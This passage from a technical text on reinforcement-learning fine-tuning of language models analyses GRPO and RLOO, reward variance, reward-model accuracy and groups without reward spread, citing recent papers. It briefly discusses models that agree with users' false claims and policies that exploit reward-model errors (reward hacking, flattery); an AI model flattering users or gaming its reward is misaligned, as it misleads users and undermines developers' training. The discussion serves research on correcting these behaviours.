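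Fine-tuning on examples can also teach a model patterns that don't carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on agent tasks with 300 steps of GRPO. Starting from a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions gave a higher training reward than starting from the base model, but no better performance on new tasks. According to the paper, fine-tuning had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then amplified. Starting from a version fine-tuned on written critiques gave results about 5% better on new tasks than either of the other starting points.

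Developers can also create spread by changing the reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles that it rarely solved. The model earned partial credit for each test it passed during the first 100 steps, and after that it earned reward only for a complete solution. It improved faster and more steadily than a model rewarded only for complete solutions from the start.

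### Reversing an entrenched behavior

The problem matters for alignment when developers want to remove a behavior that a model almost always shows. Razin and colleagues say small gradients are likely both in this situation and when a task's text looks unlike the pretraining data.

Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims in 99.9% of its responses to a certain kind of prompt. Agreeing earns a reward of 0.2 and correcting the user earns 1. As in the two-answer example, the gradient toward correcting the user is 0.0008. If all 16 responses in a group agree with the user, their advantages are all zero, so the low reward alone does not discourage agreeing. Lowering that reward to −5 has an effect only when a response in the group corrects the user. A single correction then gets an advantage of 6 instead of 0.8.

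The training objective can favor a policy that reverses the model's original behavior, even if training never reaches that policy. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would correct the user about 75% of the time, because the reward gap multiplies the original odds by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. But the gradient at the start is still 0.0008, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical.

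Average reward is a poor guide to whether the behavior has changed. If these prompts make up 2% of the training set, completely fixing the behavior on them raises the average by only 0.016, which improvements on other prompts can easily hide. Before training, developers can instead sample responses to the prompts they care about and check how often the desired behavior appears and how much the rewards vary.

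If corrections hardly ever appear, a few demonstrations may be enough to get learning started. Raising the share of corrections from 0.1% to 10% makes the gradient 90 times larger and cuts the remaining training time in the example from 1,266 to 17. Without demonstrations, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about 89% of the time needed to reach 50%, and the model's behavior would look almost unchanged during that rise.

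## Reward models whose scores are too close together

When rewards come from a learned model, their spread depends on how differently the model scores the policy's responses. The usual test of a reward model does not measure the size of these differences.

### Accuracy measures order, not distance

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks the way people do. If people would rank the four responses from the RLOO example in the order of their original rewards (0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2), a reward model that gives those rewards has an accuracy of 100%. So does a second model that gives the squeezed rewards of 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, but it gives RLOO a gradient a tenth the size. A third model that assigned the original four rewards in reverse order would have the same spread as the first but an accuracy of zero.

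A reward model should give close scores to responses that are about equally good, but close scores are a problem when the responses differ a lot in quality.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs of responses are tested. Benchmarks use fixed collections of responses, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to responses the current policy generates. On-policy accuracy is accuracy on the policy's own responses, and off-policy accuracy is accuracy on other responses.

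### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues (2025) ask how long training takes to raise the true reward, the unknown reward assumed to underlie people's preferences. The policy trains on a proxy, the reward model's score. Both rewards lie between −1 and 1. The researchers assume exact gradients and a tiny learning rate, and they measure time as in the comparison with supervised fine-tuning.

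Their first theorem covers any language model that picks tokens from logits. To raise the average reward on a prompt by $\Delta$, training needs at least

$$t\ \ge\ \frac{c}{8L^2\gamma^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma_R^2(x)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},\qquad c=\min\big\{1-e^{-\Delta/9},\ 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\big\}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2(x)$ is the variance of the proxy reward among the initial policy's responses to prompt $x$, and the bound uses its average over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum response length, and $\gamma$ is the largest value during training of the network's sensitivity from the gradient bound. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy.

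The proof has to show that the objective's higher derivatives are small as well as its initial gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly after a few steps. It still could if $\gamma$ grew a great deal. The result is only a lower bound, so a large variance does not guarantee fast training.

The second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. It uses a simplified policy in which every response has its own logit, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another. One reward model ranks all responses correctly but keeps their rewards between 0 and $1/T$, where $T$ can be as large as we like. The variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. A second reward model gives 1 to a single good response and rewards near zero to all the others, in the wrong order.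 With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. If the KL penalty is weak enough, a policy trained with the second reward model still reaches the target in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the initial probability of the good response.

The full theorem covers almost any two accuracy values, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. Rescaling rewards to a common range, for example by multiplying the first model's rewards by $T$, doesn't always fix the slow training. A slow reward model can also give nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy usually writes and a high reward to one it almost never writes, in which case its rewards already span the full range.

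The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Let A and B be two good responses. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for B. A policy that often writes A, but writes B with probability at most $1/T^2$, learns in bounded time with the first model but needs time proportional to $T$ with the second. The second model is better for a policy that often writes B and rarely writes A. All the starting policies in the theorem have the same average true reward, so differences in capability don't explain the result. A leaderboard with a single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for every policy.

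Accuracy is enough for some other uses of a reward model. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a program generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, since only the order of the scores matters.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and used Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on example answers, as the policy.

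Five reward models differed only in their training pairs. The pairs consisted of the policy's own responses for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and came from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores on half the prompts multiplied by 0.001, which left it perfectly accurate but gave its scores a low variance.

To put the reward models on one scale, the researchers scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, subtracted the mean of the 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation.

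| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After this normalization, the total variance of each model's scores is 1. Part of it is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between the average scores of different prompts. The variance column gives the first part, the only part from which the policy can learn which response is better. It is 63% for the first model but only 26% for ArmoRM, whose scores differ more from prompt to prompt. For the accurate, low-variance model, the figure of 0.111 is the average of nearly zero on the half of the prompts with shrunken scores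 and about 0.22 on the other half, so the policy in effect learns only from the second half.

Each reward model then trained the policy with RLOO in three runs, with two responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The accurate, low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

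This advantage did not last with longer training. The true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit their errors. Models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this. The accurate models also kept the policy closer to its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

### How strong the correlation is

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.834 with the gain in true reward. For on-policy accuracy, the correlations were −0.762 and −0.283.

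These numbers cover only six reward models, excluding ArmoRM, so they need careful interpretation. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, calculated from the figures in the table, so either could explain why some of the five led to larger gains than others. Only the sixth model, which is artificial, separates the two properties, and including it also makes accuracy look harmful. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gains.

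Part of the correlation with proxy reward also comes from differences in scale between reward models. If training raises the policy's average reward by one standard deviation of its rewards, the gain is 0.79 for a reward model with a variance of 0.63 but only 0.33 for one with a variance of 0.11. The true reward uses the same scale in every run, so it is the better test.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. In the last column of the table, the predictor is the average of reward variance and accuracy.

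| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Variance alone predicted the true gain much less well for the smaller policy. Combining it with accuracy improved the prediction in every row, though only slightly in the third. In that row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains.

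The last row shows the results after dividing each model's scores by its own average spread within prompts. All six models then have the same average variance, so the first theorem is no longer a reason to expect one to be slower than another. The variance before this division still correlated strongly with the proxy gain, so something other than the theorem's bound must have contributed.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant greater than one increases their variance, but in preliminary experiments it did not change the trends. When the variance is low, the expected gradient is small, so a sampled estimate of it may be mostly noise. Multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise along with the expected gradient.

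### Public reward models

A second experiment trained six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families for two epochs each, using four public reward models. The reward models score from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a common accuracy benchmark. The researchers repeated the runs with GRPO for the three smaller policies, and the table shows those policies' gains in true reward. "SFT" marks policies the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" marks Meta's instruction-tuned version.

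| Policy and method | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT, RLOO | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-1B SFT, GRPO | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RLOO | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT, GRPO | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, RLOO | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
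| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, GRPO | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.159 |

With RLOO, each policy in the table had a different best reward model, as the third theorem would suggest, although the top two for Pythia-1B were nearly tied. RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked best for the fine-tuned Llama despite a RewardBench score of only 74.5.

A wide spread of rewards makes the policy learn faster, but the policy can learn the wrong things if the reward model is inaccurate. Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and, with RLOO, always produced the largest gain in its own reward. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, and for four of the six policies it produced the smallest. Its on-policy accuracy was also the lowest, between 64% and 68%.

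### What remains under GRPO

The theorems describe gradient ascent on the expected reward, which GRPO does not follow exactly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove most of the disadvantage that the accurate, low-variance model had in the Pythia experiment. On the prompts with shrunken scores, the typical spread is about 0.0005 after normalization. If GRPO adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, as Lambert's code does, its advantages on those prompts would still be about 80% of their normal size.

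The GRPO runs don't test this, since they used only the public reward models. Razin and colleagues also sampled only two responses per prompt. When the two rewards differ, GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 however large the gap is, apart from the effect of that small constant, so the update depends only on which response scores higher.

Under these conditions, all three policies still gained the most reward when trained with RM-Gemma-2B, as measured by the reward model used in training. This remains true after dividing each gain by the reward model's spread to remove the built-in advantage. For the fine-tuned Llama, the normalized gain is 1.28 with RM-Gemma-2B and between 0.70 and 1.03 with the others. The size of the gaps between scores is therefore very unlikely to explain the larger gains. Perhaps RM-Gemma-2B gives higher scores for features that a policy can easily change.

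The choice of reward model also seemed to matter less with GRPO in some cases. For the fine-tuned Llama, the four true gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, with standard deviations of up to 0.029 across runs, so no reward model was clearly best. For the other two policies, the best reward model was the same as with RLOO.

Two parts of the argument still apply despite GRPO's rescaling. First, if the reward model gives a high score only to a response that the policy almost never writes, most groups contain no such response, so GRPO has no difference to amplify. Second, when scores are nearly equal, small errors in the reward model can decide the ranking, and GRPO then gives the resulting differences as much weight as large ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes reward hacking in image generators to this second effect.

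### Widening the scores on purpose

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRPOVI, a method that adjusts the rewards before GRPO uses them. It replaces the rewards in a group with new ones that have the largest possible variance while staying within fixed limits, keeping the same weighted average, and never ranking a worse response above a better one. This optimization problem is hard in general, but here the solution has at most three distinct values. The top responses get the upper limit, the bottom ones get the lower limit, and there may be one value in between. A simple search finds this solution almost instantly.

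With limits of 0 and 1 and equal weights, the four-response example changes as follows.

| Original reward | GRPO advantage | Adjusted reward | GRPO advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.39 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −1.18 | 0 | −1 |

The squeezed rewards would give the same result. The method loses some of the order, since the best two responses now tie. It also separates responses whose scores barely differ. Even four rewards of exactly 0.5 would become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the responses that get a 1 would depend on how the program sorts ties.

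In the actual method, the weights are the responses' probabilities under the reference model, divided by their sum. Long responses can differ by 20 in log-probability, which makes one almost 500 million times as likely as the other. Nearly all the weight may then fall on one response. That response's reward stays roughly the same, while higher rewards move to the upper limit and lower rewards move to the lower limit.

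Yang and colleagues tested GRPOVI on a Pythia policy with two public reward models, using eight responses per prompt and four runs per setting. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. After the same number of steps, GRPOVI reached a higher true reward than ordinary GRPO on both training and test prompts.

Higher variance probably does not explain this result, because GRPO's advantages have the same overall size with or without the adjustment. The adjustment only changes how they are distributed within the group. GRPOVI provably increases the variance over all possible responses, but the increase is probably small, because GRPOVI changes the rewards of only eight responses, which together usually have a tiny share of the policy's probability. The gain may come from giving middling responses more weight and outliers less, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of higher variance.

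Other researchers change how the scores are produced. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between the scores of good and bad responses, or combining several reward models so that at least one separates the policy's responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on how strongly people prefer one response, so that a larger gap between scores indicates a stronger preference. This improved learning in most of its tests on simulated robots, but the results varied widely between runs.

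Combining scores can also reduce the spread. Some developers grade responses on several criteria and average the grades. If the grades on two criteria have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a variance of $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. When the grades are uncorrelated, this is half the variance of either grade alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result and trains on one group of criteria at a time instead. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) keeps the scoring the same and rewrites the prompts to try to get responses from the current policy that earn different grades.

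Some methods deliberately bring scores closer together. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) smooths scores across responses that the reward model represents similarly, on the assumption that some of the differences are noise. This reduced the spread of scores within groups under GRPO, GSPO and RLOO.

### When less spread trains better

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that reward variance can be misleading. They consider mediocre responses, which are better than the policy's average but worse than the best available. If a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, training raises its probability first. The policy then settles on it, the reward spread collapses, and progress stalls.

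Suppose a policy gives the best response a probability of 1%, a mediocre one 10% and a bad one 89%. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. An inaccurate reward model scores the best and bad responses correctly but gives the mediocre one −1. The policy has a separate logit for each response and is trained with exact gradients.

| | True rewards | Mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward variance | 0.32 | 0.04 |
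| Time until the best response reaches 50% | more than 1,000 | about 30 |

The error cuts the initial reward variance to an eighth, yet makes the policy converge to the best response far sooner. The higher variance of the true rewards still speeds up early training. With them, the average true reward passes 0.7 after about 10 units of time, when the policy trained with the error has barely changed. Initial variance therefore helps predict early progress but is much less useful for predicting the eventual result.

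Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. Their proof assumes that responses share no features, but if the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one can help the model learn the other.

The same problem can arise with a verifier that gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, where one might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, giving a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. But partial credit helps when full success almost never occurs, as in the programming puzzles described earlier.

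### Choosing a reward model before training

Shang and colleagues also ran the largest of these comparisons, with 13 reward models, four policies and RLOO. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They report similar results with GRPO. A modified accuracy measure usually predicted the gain better, but often still poorly. It does not count a ranking error if the wrongly favored response still scores below the policy's average, because training does not normally make such a response more likely.

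*R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasoning, also found that accuracy is a weak guide to results after RLHF, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also checks the reasoning had a much higher correlation, reaching 0.947 on one benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful overall but not always predictive. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy toward longer answers, while one with 72 billion parameters kept lengths much more stable.

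Testing a new reward model on the policy's own responses takes much less compute than a training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with both the current and the candidate reward model. Developers then compute, within each prompt, the covariance between the change in score and any behavior they care about, such as length or flattery. If the covariance is positive, switching reward models should encourage the behavior. They can do the same with a stronger judge's ratings to predict whether quality will rise. The forecast applies only to the policy that wrote the samples, so developers need to repeat it as training changes the policy.

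## How much a group of right and wrong answers teaches

A verifier gives only two rewards, so the number of right answers in a group determines every advantage. We can therefore calculate how strongly GRPO updates the policy after any group, and how strongly it does so on average for a prompt with a given success rate.

### Advantages when rewards are 0 or 1

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are right. The mean reward is $k/G$. Each right answer lies $(G-k)/G$ above it and each wrong answer lies $k/G$ below it, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards is

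$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(\frac{G-k}{G}\Big)^2+\frac{G-k}{G}\Big(\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Dividing the deviations by $\sigma$ gives GRPO's advantages:

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

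Rewards of −1 and 1 would give the same advantages, but with a third reward value, wrong answers can get positive advantages. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of 0 for a response in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a right answer. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one of them also has the wrong format. That one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, as if those seven had been right. The formulas below assume only two reward values.

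### Right answers minus wrong answers

Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score vector of the right answers and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. The $k$ right answers contribute

$$\frac1G\cdot k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_+=\sigma\,\bar s_+$$

to the update, and the wrong answers contribute $-\sigma\,\bar s_-$ in the same way. The update for the prompt is therefore

$$\hat g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

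Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference in parentheses sets the direction of the update, toward the right answers and away from the wrong ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards sets its weight. If a program subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by $\sigma$, every advantage is $\sigma$ times as large as GRPO's, so the weight becomes $\sigma^2$. RLOO's weight is also $\sigma^2$, apart from a constant factor.

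The table covers every possible group of eight.

| Right answers | GRPO advantage, right | GRPO advantage, wrong | Weight with division, $\sigma$ | Weight without division, $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
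| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A group split evenly between right and wrong answers gets the largest weight, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A group of eight with one right answer gets 66% of that weight with the division and 44% without it.

The identity describes the first update on a batch and leaves out the KL penalty and the division by response length. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update, which is literally true only in their one-parameter example, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, this difference varies in length, and much of it is noise. The term $\bar s_+$ is a single response's score vector when one answer is right and the average of four score vectors when four are right.

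Suppose each score vector differs from the average for right or wrong answers to that prompt by an independent error with mean squared length $V$. GRPO's squared advantages add up to $G$ in every mixed group, so the error in the update has mean squared length $V/G$ for any $k$. A group with one right answer may therefore produce an update about as long as an evenly split group's, but with less signal. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales the signal and the error by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

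The spread of rewards is still useful for finding the prompts that provide the most signal. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) sampled a few responses to every prompt in a batch, then spent the rest of the sampling budget on the prompts whose rewards varied most. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems, ordinary GRPO needed 2.3 times as many responses as this method to reach a target accuracy.

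### The average update for a prompt

The number of right answers varies by chance from group to group. If the policy's success rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. The average score vector of a right answer is $\nabla p/p$ and that of a wrong answer is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the success rate. The difference averages $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ in every mixed group, and so

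$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma]=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom Gk p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for any policy in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, so it holds for language models as well as Bay and Yearick's one-parameter example. On average, GRPO's first update points in the direction that raises the success rate on the prompt fastest.

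RLOO's average update equals $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success rate, at every value of $p$. GRPO's average update is $\nabla p$ multiplied by a factor that depends on $p$, so GRPO in effect optimizes a different objective from the average success rate.

As groups grow, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In smaller groups it is lower, partly because some groups have no spread at all. Bay and Yearick show that the fraction a group achieves is roughly

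$$1-\frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

This approximation is too optimistic when $p$ is near 0 or 1 and the group is small. The table gives the exact group sizes that GRPO needs to reach a given fraction of the large-group update.

| Success rate | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

A group of eight achieves 93% of the large-group update at a success rate of 50%, but only 54% at 5%.

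This does not make 69 responses an efficient choice for a hard prompt. Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 5% and a budget of 690 responses allows either ten groups of 69 or about 86 groups of eight. The average update is smaller with groups of eight, but the two-thirds of those groups that have no spread add neither signal nor noise. Under the noise assumption above, the ratio of signal to noise is only about 4% lower than with groups of 69, and a higher learning rate could make up for the smaller updates. If prompts differ in difficulty, small groups also reduce the relative weight GRPO gives to the hardest and easiest ones, which changing the learning rate can't correct. RLOO avoids this because its average update doesn't depend on group size.

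Large groups may be even less efficient than this calculation suggests, because score vectors are not fully independent. *SALT* (2026) reports that the number of effectively independent update signals levels off as groups grow. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a best group size that depends on the training data and the model but not on the training budget.

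### How often a group has no spread

A group has no spread if all its answers are right, which has probability $p^G$, or if all are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a zero-spread group is therefore

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
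| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They used the share of right answers to each problem as its success rate. With these rates, the formula gives the share of groups without spread as 59% at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so Bay and Yearick conclude that 11.2% of groups would lack spread at any group size.

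The formula's figures for large groups are too high. It gives 17% for groups of 64, but only 11.2% of the actual groups, each made up of the 64 recorded answers to a problem, had no spread. It overestimates because sampling error spreads the observed shares of right answers more widely than the true success rates. Groups larger than 64 might lack spread even less often, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time but might succeed with more. The formula works well for smaller groups, judging by groups drawn directly from the recorded answers, which had no spread 43% of the time at $G=8$ and 30% at $G=16$.

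The formula needs each prompt's own success rate. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the others, its average success rate is 50%. Using that average at $G=8$, the formula predicts that 0.8% of groups lack spread, when in fact all of them do. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that using the average never overestimates the share of groups without spread. For Qwen3.5-9B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the average success rate gave a share of 56% at $G=2$, while the rates for individual prompts gave 90%.

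Such groups are also common in actual training runs, as shown by the following measurements from Nie and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (*Where Groups Split*, 2026).

| Source | Model and task | $G$ | Groups without spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 69% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8 | 54% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 8 | 47% |
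| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 8 | 63% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, logic puzzles | 8 | 57% |
| Singh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, hard MATH problems | 8 | 89% |

In the GSM8K run, 55% of groups were entirely wrong and 14.5% were entirely right. In the run on hard MATH problems, about 2% of the policy's attempts were correct. If every problem had a 2% success rate, the formula predicts that 85% of groups would be entirely wrong. Differences in difficulty between the problems could explain the gap between this prediction and the observed share.

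Bay and Yearick tested the formula by simulating training on 6,000 prompts, with success rates drawn from Big-Math and a separate parameter for each prompt. Over 150 steps at $G=8$, the share of zero-spread groups matched the formula almost perfectly and rose toward 100% as the policy learned to answer the prompts correctly. The match was almost guaranteed, because the program drew answers independently at known success rates. The simulation can't show what happens when an update for one prompt changes the answers to others, as it does in a language model.

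### When right answers become less likely

A mixed group can also push the policy in an unhelpful direction. A small step of size $\eta$ changes a response's log-probability by $\eta$ times the dot product of the update and the response's score vector. Averaged over the right answers in the group, and then over the wrong ones, the changes are

$$\eta\,\sigma\big(\|\bar s_+\|^2-\bar s_+\!\cdot\bar s_-\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\sigma\big(\bar s_+\!\cdot\bar s_--\|\bar s_-\|^2\big)$$

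The first minus the second is $\eta\sigma\|\bar s_+-\bar s_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never favors the wrong answers over the right ones. But both can become less likely. If $\bar s_+=(1,0)$ and $\bar s_-=(2,1)$, the log-probability of the right answers changes by $-\eta\sigma$ and that of the wrong ones by $-3\eta\sigma$. Here, penalizing the wrong answers also makes the right ones less likely, and this effect is larger than the increase from rewarding the right ones.

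In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update changed the log-probability of right answers in language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. They restored the original model before each question's update. For many questions, the log-probability of the right answers barely rose, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it often fell. When they set all negative advantages to zero, it usually rose much more.

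The smallest gains came from questions whose wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One of the paper's examples asks for the number of odd primes below 30. A wrong answer lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO also penalizes the correct steps that this answer shares with right answers. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), this effect grows when wrong answers resemble right ones and when the policy gave the wrong answers a low probability. The second condition fits the algebra, since improbable tokens have longer score vectors.

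The formula of Singh and colleagues implies that a small enough step still raises the success rate on average over all the groups a prompt could produce. The drops come from the particular answers in a finite group. Removing negative advantages altogether is not a good remedy either. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests after training without them, compared with 41.1% after ordinary GRPO.

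Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens that most lowered the probability of right answers. This raised the average to 41.9% and beat GRPO in all five of their comparisons. The sizes of the gains are uncertain. The largest, from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, is about what five more correct answers on a 40-question test would produce.

Right answers that the group doesn't contain can also lose probability. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a rare correct method that the policy uses with probability $\tau$. The probability that a group is mixed but contains no example of this method is

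$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\tau=0.02$, the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare correct method is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight and 27% for groups of 64. Very small groups often have no spread in rewards, and very large ones usually include the rare method, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to reinforce only the common methods.

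In the paper's tests on competition problems, training with GRPO on eight responses per prompt instead of two improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right. Giving less weight to groups with many right answers raised that chance from 64.1% to 70.3% on average for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Missing some correct methods is probably not the only cause of the lower chance, because Plyusov and colleagues saw similar losses in mazes with only one correct path.

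### Larger gradients without larger gains

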